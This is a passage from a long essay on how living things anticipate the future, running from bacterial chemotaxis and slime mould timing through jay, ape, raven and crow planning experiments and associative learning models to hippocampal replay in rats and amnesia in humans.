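R is the number of receptor units, and X is the number of readout molecules, such as CheY, that store what the receptors sense. The cell has to copy all of them before it divides, so it needs more resources for them as the growth rate λ rises. The other term is the power needed to run the system. Δμ is the energy used in one cycle of adding and removing phosphate, τᵣ is how long a readout molecule keeps its information, and c converts energy into the same units as protein. Halving τᵣ doubles the power needed, and a perfectly up-to-date reading would need infinite power.

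The most predictive information therefore also requires the most resources, so a cell that used its limited resources to store as much as possible about the past would not make the best predictions. Malaguti and ten Wolde (2021), in *Theory for the optimal detection of time-varying signals in cellular sensing systems*, derive how a cell should divide its resources. It should have just enough readout molecules to store the independent measurements its receptors can make, and just enough energy to store them reliably. They calculate that the time over which *E. coli* averages its receptor signals, about 0.1 seconds, is both necessary and sufficient for navigating centimetre-long gradients.

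Tjalma and colleagues compared the best design with a real cell, using a tagging time of 10 seconds and about 10,000 signalling molecules. The real cell came close to the best design in shallow gradients. In steeper ones it stored more information about the past but predicted less well. They conclude that evolution has tuned the system to shallow gradients. That may be right, but they also acknowledge that biologists usually don't know what signals cells meet in nature. It would be circular to infer the habitat from the cell's memory and then use that habitat to show that the memory is optimal.

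An "optimal" cell can still fall far short of what physics allows. Mattingly and colleagues calculated how much an ideal sensor could learn by counting every aspartate molecule that reached it. In shallow gradients, *E. coli* captured at best about 1.4 per cent of this, mainly because its own signalling is noisy. In a centimetre-long gradient, a typical cell obtains about 0.01 bits a second, so it needs about 100 seconds, or around a hundred runs, to gain one bit. Even so, it climbs nearly as fast as any cell could with so little information. Ten Wolde's theory is compatible with this, because it describes the best design for a given budget, but it doesn't explain why the budget isn't larger.

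In all of these results, a signal "predicts" the future if it is merely correlated with what happens later. A falling barometer predicts rain in this way, though nobody thinks it has a goal. The cell differs from a barometer because it acts on the signal, and evolution has probably favoured cells whose signals predicted well. On the functional reading, that is enough to say the cell pursues richer water a second or two away. But the signal that predicts a rise in concentration also records a rise that has already happened. Becker and colleagues put "expects" in inverted commas when they write that a bacterium expects the concentration to keep rising, and nothing in the mechanism requires a literal expectation.

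### Preparing for the next environment

Bacteria can also keep traces of the past for much longer than ten seconds. Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2023) report in *Bacterial memory in antibiotic resistance evolution and nanotechnology in evolutionary biology* that an hour without a carbon source made *E. coli* a hundred times as likely to survive four days of an antibiotic. Heat makes some proteins clump together, and cells that inherited the clumps survived the same heat stress 20 per cent more often than cells that did not.

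To count as anticipation, even in the functional sense, a response should exist because the earlier event has tended to come before the later one. The memory here clearly improves what happens later, but it may not meet that test. Starvation pushes some cells into a dormant state, and dormant cells are hard for antibiotics to kill, so their survival could be a side effect of starvation.

Two sets of experiments come close to showing that microbes anticipate the future. When a mammal swallows *E. coli*, the bacteria become warmer first and run short of oxygen later, as they move into the gut. In 2008, Ilias Tagkopoulos, Yir-Chung Liu and Saeed Tavazoie found that raising only the temperature changed the activity of many genes in much the same way as lowering the oxygen. To test whether this was an unavoidable effect of heat on the cell's chemistry, they also grew bacteria in an environment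 where oxygen rose after warming instead of falling. The link between the two responses weakened in fewer than 100 generations.

Amir Mitchell and his colleagues reported similar results in 2009. In the gut, *E. coli* usually meets the sugar lactose before the sugar maltose. Lactose turned on some of the genes for using maltose, but maltose did not turn on the genes for using lactose. Bacteria grown first on lactose also did better when moved to maltose. After about 500 generations with lactose and no maltose, the bacteria had lost the early response. The team also found that mild heat, which yeast meets early in fermentation, protected it against the oxidative stress that comes later, while exposure in the opposite order gave no such benefit. The order should have mattered less if each stress had only triggered a general stress response.

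Tjalma and colleagues note that preparing for predicted changes can help a microbe grow faster, as long as it predicts them further ahead than the time it needs to respond. If changes are completely unpredictable, a cell can only wait and react, or a population can keep some of its members in a different state in case conditions change. If changes are as regular as day and night, a cell can anticipate them with just an internal clock.

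In both sets of experiments, the anticipatory response evolved in the population through mutation and selection, and each cell inherited it. No single bacterium learned that maltose follows lactose. Zhang and colleagues make a similar distinction based on time, using "memory" for effects that last from seconds to a few generations and "adaptation" for changes measured after days or months of repeated growth. A bacterium that turns on its maltose genes before maltose arrives therefore resembles the young squirrel that hoards before its first winter. The goal distance may be the time between two meals, but the cell need not represent the second meal.

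### The slime mould that slows down on time

The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum*, a single cell with many nuclei, seems to have learned within its own lifetime to anticipate a regular event. In 2008, Tetsu Saigusa and colleagues let slime moulds crawl along a lane in warm, moist air and made the air cooler and drier for ten minutes at the start of each hour. The moulds slowed down each time. After three of these shocks the researchers kept the air warm and moist, but many moulds still slowed down at about the time the fourth shock would have come. The effect also appeared with other intervals, from about 30 to 90 minutes, so a built-in hourly rhythm would not explain it.

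The response faded after the shocks stopped. But a single new shock, hours later, could make a mould slow down again one interval afterwards, so it had apparently kept some trace of the interval. Selection cannot explain this, because the same individual received the shocks and later slowed down.

Saigusa and his colleagues proposed a mechanism that does not require the mould to represent the next shock. The mould contains many chemical rhythms of different speeds, and regular shocks bring those with a matching period into step. These rhythms stay in step for a while after the shocks stop, and together they slow the mould. Similarly, if you push a row of playground swings once every three seconds, the swings whose natural period is three seconds move the most and keep moving for a while after you stop.

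This is a mechanism for anticipating when the shock will come, and the slime mould's goal distance could be as much as an hour and a half. But the rhythms would contain no information about what the shock is like. Hoerl and McCormack could treat the mould like the dog that goes to the porch at six o'clock because of its internal clock.

### The two-headed flatworm

The flatworm is a more promising example of a representation, because what it stores can differ from anything present in its body. Chis-Ciure and Levin describe a stable pattern of voltages in the worm's tissues that determines how many heads it will grow after an injury. Researchers can change the pattern in a one-headed worm to a pattern for two heads, and the worm will grow two after a later cut. In their account, the pattern represents a "correct" flatworm, guides the cells as they rebuild the body, and determines when they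 stop. Evolution produced the mechanism that stores the pattern, but the two-headed target came from the experimenters rather than from evolution or the worm's own learning.

If this account is accurate, the pattern stands for a body plan, and the cells can use it even when that body does not exist. It is less clear that the pattern can be wrong in the way a map is wrong when it shows a bridge that isn't there. The pattern for two heads is more like an instruction to build a bridge, which isn't wrong because the bridge hasn't been built. The pattern may still be a goal, because goals don't describe how things are now either.

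Like a thermostat's set point, the pattern is not tied to a particular time, and it can persist in an uncut worm indefinitely. The goal distance is therefore best measured as the time from the cut until the worm has grown the heads.

A simpler explanation is that the altered voltages make each wound grow a head, so a worm with a wound at each end would grow two without anything in the worm specifying that number. Researchers could test this by grafting a second head onto a worm with the altered pattern and then making a wound that would normally lead to regrowth. The cells should not add a third head if they compare the body with a target of two, but they probably will if each wound follows its own rule.

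### Objections to basal cognition

Levin's work is part of basal cognition, a field that studies memory, learning and decision-making in cells and organisms without brains. Chis-Ciure and Levin reply to several of its critics.

The philosopher Fred Adams argues that biologists use words like "memory" and "decision" too loosely when they apply them to cells. In his view, cognition requires representations that are about something, present that thing in a particular way, and can be false. As an example of the second condition, someone can want to meet the mayor but not the woman who parks across her drive, even if they are the same person, because she thinks of that person in two different ways.

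Chis-Ciure and Levin answer that tissues meet these conditions in a basic form. The flatworm's pattern is about a body that does not exist yet. The voltages are arbitrary signs, since they don't contain the forces that shape a head and work only because cells respond to them in a shared way. Cells can also misread the pattern and build something abnormal. This is a reasonable answer to the demand that representations be about something, and a partial answer to the demand that they can be wrong. But a sign can be arbitrary, as a red traffic light is, without presenting the same thing in different ways. Adams could therefore accept all the biology and still deny that the tissue has thoughts about its future body.

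Carrie Figdor, also a philosopher, objects that researchers assign functions such as memory too freely across species. She thinks a cognitive function is tied to the physical parts that carry it out and to the history in which they evolved together. Otherwise, biologists could group a bacterium's methyl tags with a dog's memory simply because both preserve information.

Chis-Ciure and Levin reply that the test is whether calling a system cognitive helps researchers predict it, control it and make discoveries. Levin applies the same test to goals. This justifies using the word in the laboratory, but Figdor's point still limits what researchers can infer from it. The same laws of aerodynamics apply to the wings of bats and flies, but nobody can learn how a fly's wing develops by studying a bat's. Similarly, the theory of optimal prediction might apply to both bacteria and dogs without making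 bacterial memory evidence about what dogs can imagine.

The most direct challenge to the evidence is a 2021 review by Loy and colleagues. According to Chis-Ciure and Levin, the review concluded that experiments on associative learning in single-celled organisms, including *E. coli*, *Paramecium* and *Physarum*, have clear limitations and that other researchers have been unable to replicate at least some of them. Chis-Ciure and Levin agree that such experiments are difficult and welcome the correction, but think the wider body of results still justifies optimism. They also quote the biologist Lars Chittka, who sees no clear line between simple learning and cognition.

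Chittka's point is about how to classify learning that has already been found, so it can't make up for a failed replication. But the failures affect only part of the case. Chemotactic memory does not depend on associative learning, and several methods have confirmed it. The anticipatory genes depend on evolution rather than learning. The slime mould's timing is not an association between two stimuli, though caution about *Physarum* is sensible here too. The failures most threaten the claim that a single cell can learn during its life that one arbitrary event predicts another. According to Chis-Ciure and Levin, simulated networks of interacting genes can learn this, which makes the claim plausible but doesn't show that living cells can.

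### An experiment to separate the readings

An experiment could use *Physarum*, because one slime mould can be cut into many genetically identical pieces. Researchers would expose the pieces to two harmless chemicals that have no natural connection with danger. Some pieces would receive cold, dry air half an hour after chemical A and a strong salt solution half an hour after chemical B. For other pieces, the pairings would be reversed. A control group would receive the same chemicals and shocks at unrelated times.

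If the pieces with regular pairings slowed down before the shocks and the others did not, the individual pieces would have learned the pairing. Evolution could not have prepared them for an arbitrary pairing, and selection would have had no time to act during the experiment. A general rhythm would not explain the result either, as long as the researchers varied the time between trials.

The decisive step would be to change one outcome without presenting its cue. The researchers would expose the trained pieces to salt until it no longer slowed them, then present A and B separately with no shock. Psychologists use the same method with rats, for example by making a food unpleasant and testing whether the rat still works for it.

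A mould that had learned only "after B, slow down" would still slow down after B. One that used information about what was coming should, from the first trial, slow down after A but carry on after B. Slowing after A would be a control, showing that contact with salt had not erased the training or made the mould less sensitive to everything. Pieces trained with the pairings reversed would show whether the result depended on the chemicals themselves.

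If the mould passed, there would be good reason to think that it represented an outcome half an hour away, and Levin would have much stronger evidence that a single cell can have a goal about the future. Hoerl and McCormack could still reply that the cue made the mould represent the salt, but not that the salt was half an hour away. If the mould failed, its slowing would still have a distant function, but there would be no reason to think that anything inside it represented the salt.

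## Whether other animals plan for needs they do not yet have

A jay can hide peanuts this evening and eat them tomorrow without having planned to. It may want peanuts now, it may hide leftovers by instinct, or it may have been rewarded for hiding peanuts in that spot before. A decisive test of planning has to rule out all three explanations. Ruling out a present need matters most for testing the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis that only humans act for needs they do not feel now.

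Excluding all of these at once is difficult. Experimenters can avoid inborn routines by giving animals unfamiliar tools, but they then have to train the animals with rewards to use them. They can avoid the training by studying something the species already does, such as hiding food, but the animals may then be following an inherited rule. Rewarded training is mostly a problem in experiments on apes, ravens and crows, and inherited rules are mostly a problem in experiments on jays.

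### Jays and tomorrow's breakfast

In 2007 Raby and colleagues tested whether western scrub jays, North American relatives of crows, would store food for the next morning. *Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays' caching for the future* (Amodio, Brea and colleagues, 2021) describes the procedure. For six days, each bird started the day in one of two compartments, one of which always had food for the first two hours while the other never did. For the rest of the day the birds had only powdered food, which they could eat freely but could not hide. On the sixth evening the experimenters opened both compartments and gave the birds whole items of food. This was the birds' only chance in the experiment to hide any food.

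The eight jays hid about 16.3 items on average in the compartment without breakfast and about 5.4 in the other, according to the review *Time in mind*. *Episodic memory in animals?* describes another experiment, in which the jays found peanuts in one compartment in the morning and kibble in the other. They preferred to store in each compartment the food they had not found there.

Past reward cannot explain these choices, because the birds had never hidden or recovered food in the experiment before. They had also eaten, so their stomachs were not empty, although a compartment where a bird has often been hungry might make it feel hungry again. The more serious problem is that the jays could have been following an inborn rule. The psychologist Sara Shettleworth suggested that they may tend to store each food in places where they have not found it before. Spreading food out would protect it from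 thieves, and wild American crows carry walnuts up to two kilometres from the tree before hiding them. A jay that followed this rule, known as *compensatory caching*, would need to remember where it had found each food but would not need to anticipate the next day.

Amodio and colleagues designed a test in which a planner and a compensatory cacher should store food in different places. In one of their two experiments, six Eurasian jays visited three compartments in rotation, one a day for nine days, and found food only on alternate days. A bird that found food on day 1 visited the first compartment on days 1, 4 and 7 and found food twice. It visited the second on days 2, 5 and 8 and found food once, and the third on days 3, 6 and 9 and found food twice. A compensatory cacher should favour the second compartment, where it had found food least often. If the pattern continued, the bird would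 be in the first compartment on day 10 and find nothing, so a planner should favour the first.

The jays did neither when they had 15 minutes to hide food in any of the compartments, three hours after their last visit. Amodio and colleagues compared nine statistical models of the results, and the most probable, at 0.72, was that the birds had no preference between compartments. Compensatory caching had a probability of 0.16 and planning 0.002. The three birds that had found food on the first day hid 7, 22 and 25 items, and divided them as evenly as possible. Each bird put its one leftover item in the first compartment, as a planner would, but one item per bird is weak evidence of planning.

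The other experiment alternated two foods instead of food and no food, and it also supported neither account. One of its six birds hid nothing, and another hid a single item.

This is only weak evidence that jays do not plan, because the task was harder than the one in 2007. The birds had to combine a three-day cycle with a two-day cycle, after visits of 15 minutes rather than two hours. A wild jay probably never finds food that appears on such a schedule. Amodio and colleagues tested each bird only once, so they say they can rule out only very large effects of planning or compensatory caching.

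A more direct repetition also failed. *Dimensions of corvid consciousness* reports that Canada jays did not show the scrub jays' preference. Species may well differ, but the breakfast result depends heavily on eight scrub jays. Amodio and colleagues called for other researchers to repeat the experiment with the same species. *Time in mind*, published in 2026, still uses the original experiment as its example of foresight in scrub jays.

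### Food that a jay does not want yet

In another 2007 experiment, Correia and colleagues tried to separate what scrub jays wanted when storing food from what they would want when recovering it. They used *specific satiety*, in which an animal that has eaten a lot of one food loses interest in it but still wants others. They fed the jays one food, then let them store both that food and a second one. Some of the birds ate the second food before recovery, so they would then want the first. These birds came to store more of the first food than their appetite when storing it would suggest.

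This is the most direct test of the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis in jays, but it did not rule out past reward as an explanation. The birds stored and recovered food several times. A jay that found food it now wanted might have remembered storing it and become more likely to do the same next time. Amodio and colleagues point out that this could explain the choices in the second and third sessions. The jay would need a good memory of the earlier event but would not have to think about the next one.

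*Indicators and Criteria of Consciousness in Animals and Intelligent Machines* reports that Suddendorf and Corballis also objected that the jays did not prefer to store the food that would become more desirable. This objection is compatible with the result because the experiment compared different groups of birds, and one group could store more of a food than another group did without storing more of it than of the alternative.

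Cheke and Clayton (2011), in *Eurasian jays overcome their current desires to anticipate two distinct future needs*, tried to answer the critics by giving each bird two future desires to provide for. The jays stored food appropriately for both, despite a conflicting present appetite. But these birds also had several sessions to learn from what they recovered.

Amodio and colleagues note that learning at recovery and compensatory caching can together explain all the positive findings, although learning at recovery cannot explain the breakfast result and compensatory caching cannot explain the satiety results. Someone who shares Moshe Bar's suspicion of explanations that change from case to case may find this unconvincing, but a bird could easily have both an inherited rule for spreading its food and an ability to learn from what it finds.

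Even if jays do anticipate recovering their food, they may not represent when they will recover it. *No evidence of temporal preferences in caching by Western scrub-jays (Aphelocoma californica)* reports that jays stored similar amounts of food in trays they would get back after 1, 25 or 49 hours. In another experiment, even a delay as short as seven minutes did not make a tray more attractive. The jays may have known the delays and not cared, or they may not have known them at all. In either case, recovering food after 49 hours does not show that a jay was planning 49 hours ahead.

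### Apes that save tools

Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call studied planning that didn't involve storing food, by testing whether great apes would keep a tool for later. They trained five bonobos and five orangutans to use a tool to get a treat out of an apparatus, as Scientific American reports. They then blocked the apparatus and let each ape choose from one useful tool and three useless objects. The ape had to leave for a waiting room, and the experimenters cleared away whatever it left behind. An hour later it could return and, if it had the useful tool, get the treat.

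In *Apes save tools for future use* (2006), Mulcahy and Call report that apes took, kept and brought back suitable tools more often than expected from a baseline, including when the delay was 14 hours. In a third experiment, the apes could choose a tool without seeing the apparatus.

The apes had already earned treats with these tools, so Mulcahy and Call tested whether reward alone made apes carry them. Apes that were new to the study also chose a tool and left, but they received a treat for returning with the right one, without using it. If reward alone were enough, these apes should have learned to carry the right tool too, but they returned with it on only 2 of 16 occasions.

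Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, replies that the conditions differed in another way. In the main experiments, an ape got food as soon as it put the tool into the apparatus. In the control, the treat came long after the ape picked up the tool, and nothing the ape did with the tool produced the treat. An animal that learns by association should find it harder to connect the tool with the treat in the control. The experiment also did not rule out that the apes already wanted the treat when they picked up the tool.

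Later studies of apes have given mixed results. In one, chimpanzees failed to save tokens that they could exchange for food an hour later. *Great apes can defer exchange* reports a similar test in which chimpanzees and orangutans succeeded, which is good evidence that the earlier failure did not show a general inability. But the paper acknowledges that, after so much training, the apes may have picked the token simply because it had often brought food.

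### Ravens, stones and bottle caps

Kabadayi and Osvath (2017) gave ravens a similar test in *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering*. They taught five birds to open a box of food by dropping a stone through a tube, KQED reports. The birds also learned to trade a bottle cap to a person for food. Ravens do neither in the wild, as a researcher points out in National Geographic's *We Knew Ravens Are Smart. But Not This Smart* (2017), so an inborn routine is an unlikely explanation.

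With the box gone, each raven chose between the stone and three objects that would not work, such as toys that were too light or too bulky. The box came back 15 minutes later. The ravens chose correctly far more often than the 25 per cent expected by chance, both with the stone and with the bottle cap, and they also succeeded when the delay was 17 hours. In later trials, they could also choose a small piece of dog food to eat at once, but they usually took the object that would earn better food later. They did this most reliably when they could use the object immediately, which Kabadayi and Osvath took as a sign that ravens consider how far away a future event is.

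But the stone was the right choice in every trial with the box. A raven that had learned to like stones would have scored well without expecting the box to return. The ravens had at least eight training trials with the stone and 35 with the bottle cap, and had time to learn that the other objects earned them nothing. They also kept earning food throughout the test. Hampton (2019), in *Parallel overinterpretation of behavior of apes and corvids*, concludes that the experiment "does not demonstrate planning in ravens" and asks for designs that explicitly test other explanations.

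### How a stone becomes worth more than food

Lind's simulations show how a bird could come to prefer a stone to food without thinking about what the stone is for. They use a learning model from *The power of associative learning and the ontogeny of optimal behaviour* (Enquist, Lind and Ghirlanda, 2016).

The model depends on *conditioned reinforcement*, in which something that regularly comes before a reward becomes rewarding itself. A trainer who makes a clicking sound before feeding a rabbit will soon have a rabbit that works for the click. In the model, an animal therefore learns two kinds of value. One, v, is the value of taking a particular action when it meets a particular thing, such as picking up a stone. The other, w, is the value of meeting the thing at all. After each action, both values move toward the value of whatever the animal meets next:

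Δv = α(u′ + w′ − v)

Δw = α(u′ + w′ − w)

Here u′ is the inborn value of what comes next, w′ is its learned value, and α is the learning rate. Lind set α at 0.2 and the inborn value of the best food at 6. Stones and boxes have no inborn value.

Suppose a raven picks up a stone, drops it in the box and gets food. The box's learned value rises from 0 to 0.2 × 6 = 1.2. The stone gains nothing, because the box's value was still 0 when the raven reached it. On the second trial, the stone leads to a box worth 1.2, so the stone gains 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.24. Each further trial moves the box's value toward the food's and the stone's value toward the box's. Value spreads backwards along the sequence one step at a time, without the raven having to imagine the sequence.

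The value of picking up the stone starts at 1 and rises in the same way. If we ignore a small penalty that Lind attaches to each action, it is about 3.1 after eight rewarded trials and almost 6 after 35.

The model then chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^v, so a higher value makes an action more likely but not certain. Lind gave the inferior dog food a value of 2. A bird that had learned this value would be about three times as likely to choose an object that had been rewarded in eight trials as to choose the dog food. After 35 trials, it would be about 53 times as likely. The bird would be choosing what it currently valued most, even though it would appear to have great self-control.

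These values are long-term memories that do not fade while the bird waits, so a 17-hour delay is hardly more difficult for a simulated raven than a 15-minute one. Lind compares this with a dog that has learned to put its toys in a basket for a reward and still knows how the next day. If the ravens solved the task this way, the 17 hours measures how long their learning lasts, not how far ahead they looked.

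Lind ran 500 simulated animals through each version of the two studies. The simulations reproduced the main patterns, including the higher scores of the ravens, which had more training than the apes and had learned that the other objects were useless. Like the ravens, the simulated animals did best when they could use the object at once, because they then earned food more often. The ravens' better performance in those trials therefore does not show that they considered how long they would have to wait. The simulations closely matched the results with bottle caps, underestimated how well ravens did with stones, and were least accurate for the apes' control experiment.

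A simpler model, in which only v could change, did not reproduce the experimental results. Its simulated animals did not learn to choose a tool that brought no immediate reward, and its simulated ravens took the dog food. The experiments therefore rule out the simplest kind of reward learning, but not the kind that most animals probably have.

Lind's simulations are a strong argument that the ape and raven results do not require foresight, but weaker evidence of what the animals were doing. Lind had to choose the starting values and assume how much the ravens preferred one food to another, so the simulations are only roughly comparable with the animals. The model also leaves out hunger and thirst, and Lind does not apply it to jays storing food.

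Part of the remaining disagreement is about the word "planning". Osvath and Kabadayi define flexible planning as making decisions about futures that an agent cannot currently perceive, in areas where it has no inborn predisposition. Lind points out that the model meets this definition, even though it cannot simulate a future or travel mentally in time. By the definitions at the start, the model could have a goal distance of 17 hours and a planning depth of zero.

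### Crows that choose between useful tools

A raven that chooses stones because it likes them will fail a test that sometimes requires a hook. Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues (2020) used this kind of test in *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use*. Their team included researchers who had disagreed about earlier results, including Thomas Suddendorf and Nicola Clayton, and registered the method in advance.

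They had good reason to offer several valuable tools. In an experiment they cite, children saw a problem and then chose between two valuable objects, only one of which would solve it. Children under five chose at random, though they remembered the problem. A child could therefore pass the usual test, which offers one valuable object among worthless ones, just by picking the valuable one.

The crows first learned to use a stick to get food from a tube, drop a stone onto a platform in a box, and put a hook into a dispenser. Six of the nine crows got past this stage and then learned the order of events in the test, using only the tube. A crow saw the baited tube for a minute and moved to the next compartment. Five minutes later, it could choose one object from a stick, a stone, a hook, a ball and a small piece of food. Ten minutes after that, it could return to the tube.

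Four crows learned the best choice in each setup, which was to take the stick when the tube held meat and the objects included apple, and to take the meat and ignore the tube when the two foods were swapped.

In the test, the crows saw the box that needed a stone and the dispenser that needed a hook on alternate trials, so the right tool on one trial was wrong on the next. The stick, which had earned the most food in the previous stage, was now always wrong. The four crows made 9, 7, 7 and 3 correct choices out of 10, when guessing would give about 2. If the crows had learned to ignore the ball and the apple, guessing would give about 3.3, but the first three crows still did better than chance.

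A general liking for one tool does not easily explain these results, and New Caledonian crows do not naturally use stone tools. But before the test, each crow had learned that stones go with the box and hooks go with the dispenser. If seeing the box makes stones more attractive for five minutes, the crow will choose the stone without thinking about the ten minutes after that. Lind's model could not produce this choice as it stands, because the box is out of sight when the crow chooses. It probably could with an added short-term memory of what the animal had just seen.

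Boeckle and colleagues consider associative learning unlikely but say they cannot rule it out completely. To test for it, they suggest removing or destroying the apparatus in front of the crow before the crow chooses. A crow that was preparing for the future should then take the apple, while one that merely associated the box with stones should still take the stone. The experiment also leaves open whether the crows were acting on a present need, since they presumably wanted meat the whole time.

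*Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?* reports that squirrel monkeys passed a test of planning for future needs that differed from their present ones, while rats and rhesus macaques failed. It adds that critics do not accept even the successes as human-like foresight.

### How long animals wait for more food

Researchers have compared many more species on patience than on planning. They usually offer an animal a small reward now or a larger one after a delay, then lengthen the delay until the animal stops waiting. Carrion crows and ravens will hold off taking a reward for several minutes to get a better one, according to *Dimensions of corvid consciousness*. In studies from 2005 and 2007 by Jeffrey Stevens, Alexandra Rosati and their colleagues, monkeys and apes could have two pieces of food immediately or six later. Cotton-top tamarins waited about 8 seconds, common marmosets about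 14, bonobos a little over a minute and chimpanzees about two minutes.

People often accept a delay of a month for a larger sum of money, over 20,000 times as long as the two minutes chimpanzees have waited for more food, but the tasks are too different for this ratio to compare their horizons. A person who chooses the later payment can do other things in the meantime, while a chimpanzee sits in front of the food. The person can also read how long the delay will be, which the chimpanzee has to learn by waiting. Money doesn't spoil, and the person can spend it on whatever she turns out to need. When Rosati and her colleagues gave people and chimpanzees a similar choice with food, the chimpanzees were more willing to wait two minutes than the people were.

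Animals also usually make the choice many times in a row, which changes which option is best. Suppose a new trial begins g seconds after the animal gets its food. An animal that always takes two pieces immediately gets 2/g pieces a second, and one that always waits d seconds for six pieces gets 6/(g + d). These rates are equal when d = 2g. An animal that wanted as much food as possible should therefore wait up to two minutes if g is one minute, but only up to 20 seconds if g is ten seconds. The same animal could look patient or impatient depending on how the experimenter spaces the trials.

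Animals can also simply learn to wait, as Hoerl and McCormack point out. Lind's example is young predators, which learn to stalk prey because rushing at it does not work. Shore crabs and bluegill sunfish pass up poor prey when better prey is common. These animals give up food now and get more later, but few people would take this as evidence that crabs think about the future.

### Paths in the rat's hippocampus

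These experiments all infer what happened in an animal's head from its later behaviour. Brain recordings can give more direct evidence of looking ahead. The hippocampus, a region involved in memory and navigation, contains *place cells*, each most active when the animal is in a particular place. Researchers can record many of these cells at once and work out which place they are signalling, even when the animal is somewhere else.

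In 2013 Brad Pfeiffer and David Foster recorded place cells in rats exploring an open arena two metres square, with 36 small food wells. The rats alternated between searching for food in unpredictable places and returning to a "home" well where they knew they would find it. When a rat paused, its place cells sometimes became active in a rapid sequence that traced a path across the arena. Before a trip home, these paths tended to lead from the rat's position to the home well and resembled the route it then took, even when the rat had not made that particular trip before.

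Each sequence lasted only a fraction of a second but traced a path that would take the rat seconds to run. The longest straight line in the arena is about 2.8 metres, which a rat moving at 20 centimetres a second would cover in 14 seconds. This horizon is much shorter than the 17 hours in the raven experiment, but the sequences are better evidence of planning depth because they apparently represent the route before the rat runs it.

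The sequences may not always be plans. In 2015, Silva, Feng and Foster found that they required previous experience of the path, but Ólafsdóttir and colleagues found sequences that same year for a rewarded part of a maze that rats had seen but not yet entered. Corballis took such recordings as support for mental time travel in rodents. Hoerl and McCormack could answer that a path is an arrangement of places, and that a rat can run through one in its head without representing it as something that will happen later. The rat also wants the food now, so the recordings are not evidence against the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis.

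### Results that would change the argument

The table gives the longest delay at which each species succeeded in these planning tests, except for the rat, where it gives the time that the rat's brain activity covered. For the other species, the delay is only an upper limit on how far ahead the animal may have been looking.

| Species | Longest delay shown | What the experiments excluded | What they did not exclude |
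|---|---|---|---|
| Western scrub jay | Overnight | Past reward for storing food, in the breakfast test; present appetite for the particular food, in the satiety test | Compensatory caching, in the breakfast test; learning from earlier recoveries, in the satiety test |
| Bonobo and orangutan | 14 hours | The sight of the apparatus as a prompt | A present desire for the treat; past reward for choosing the same tool |
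| Raven | 17 hours | An inborn routine; the simplest kind of reward learning | A present desire for food; value that the stone or bottle cap had acquired in training |
| New Caledonian crow | 10 minutes from choice to use | A general preference for the most rewarded tool | A present desire for meat; a learned link between each apparatus and its tool |
| Rat | Seconds | A response based only on the rat's current position | A present desire for food; a path with no representation of time |

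No delay in the table comes near two weeks, the limit that Levin suggests for dogs, and none of these experiments tested a dog.

Combining the breakfast and crow experiments could exclude all of the simpler explanations. Researchers would teach crows that a stone releases water from one box and a hook releases meat from another. Separately, and without any tools, the crows would learn that a night in the left-hand room leaves them thirsty and a night in the right-hand room leaves them hungry. One evening, after the crows had eaten and drunk as much as they wanted, the researchers would signal which room they were going to. The crows would then choose one tool to take with them.

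A crow that took the stone before a night in the left-hand room would not be thirsty, would have no instinct about stones and rooms, and would never have been rewarded for that choice. The researchers would have to check, for example by offering the crow water, that the signal itself had not made it thirsty. If several crows chose correctly on their first attempt, that would be a reason to doubt the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis. Hoerl and McCormack might also want the choice to depend on when the crow would be in each room. A rotation like the one Amodio and colleagues used could test this, since the right choice depends on which day comes next.

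The evidence that these birds plan would be weaker if crows kept choosing the matching tool after watching someone take the apparatus away. The breakfast result would also be weaker evidence of planning if scrub jays still stored most of their food in the compartment without breakfast after learning that they would never spend another morning there.

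## How memory and planning depth are related in humans

Unlike jays, people can describe the futures they imagine, and some people have lost the memory of their past, so researchers can test whether losing memory also impairs imagining the future. Levin draws memory and anticipation as two halves of one shape, and Suddendorf and Corballis think that people build imagined futures from episodic memories. Levin does not claim that the halves must match, since he draws a dog with a long past and a short future. But both accounts give reason to expect that someone who loses the memory of her past will also lose much of her ability to imagine her future.

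### Amnesia and imagined scenes

After a motorcycle accident, the patient known as K.C. could not recall a single event from his life. When he tried to imagine what he might be doing in the future, he described a mental "blankness". According to *Contributions of Episodic Memory to Imagining the Future* (2022), he still had his general knowledge and knew facts about himself, and his case led Tulving to suggest that people need to remember past episodes to imagine future ones. *Memory, Imagination, and Predicting the Future* points out that K.C.'s injuries were so widespread that nobody could tell which damaged region was responsible. H.M., another amnesic patient, seemed to have a similar difficulty imagining the future. He answered "whatever is beneficial" when somebody asked him in 1992 what he would do the next day.

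Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues (2007), in *Patients with hippocampal amnesia cannot imagine new experiences*, tested five amnesic patients with damage to the hippocampus on both sides of the brain, along with ten healthy people of similar age, education and IQ. Each participant imagined ten scenes and described them aloud. Seven were ordinary places, such as a beach, a pub and a museum, and three were possible events in their own future, such as something that might happen next weekend.

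On a scale from 0 to 60 for the richness of what they imagined, the patients scored 27.5 on average and the healthy participants scored 45.1. The largest difference was in whether the parts of a scene fitted together. The researchers calculated a score for spatial coherence from participants' choices among statements such as "it was a collection of separate images". The patients scored 0.1 and the healthy participants scored 3.7.

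The patients had not simply forgotten what they were doing, since a reminder stayed in front of them and they did not repeat themselves. They also did not seem to lack ideas for what to put in the scenes, because one patient did no better when the researchers gave him pictures, sounds and smells to use.

The patients had the same difficulty imagining ordinary places as imagining future events. Someone who imagines a beach but cannot work out where the pier is in relation to the gulls has a problem with space, whether or not the scene is set in the future. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the hippocampus helps people build scenes than that people need to remember the past to imagine the future.

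### The constructive account

Daniel Schacter and Donna Rose Addis explain the link with their *constructive episodic simulation hypothesis*. They propose that people rebuild a memory from stored details rather than replay it like a recording, and that they can recombine the same details to imagine events that have not happened. To imagine a friend's wedding next June, you might combine her face from last week's lunch, the church from a holiday and the music from someone else's wedding. The same flexibility would explain some memory errors, such as placing a person at a party she did not attend.

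Brain scans fit this account. In a 2007 experiment, Addis, Alana Wong and Schacter gave people a cue word and asked them either to remember a past event or to imagine a future one. Once people had chosen an event and were adding details, both tasks activated much the same regions, including parts of the hippocampus and the prefrontal cortex. But shared activity does not show that one task depends on the other. Reading a novel would activate many of the same regions as reading a tax form, yet people can do either without the other.

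*Patient HC with developmental amnesia can construct future scenarios* contrasts the constructive account with the idea that memory, imagination and navigation all depend on building coherent scenes. On that view, K.C.'s blankness about the future might result from damage to something that both remembering and imagining need, rather than from his lost memories.

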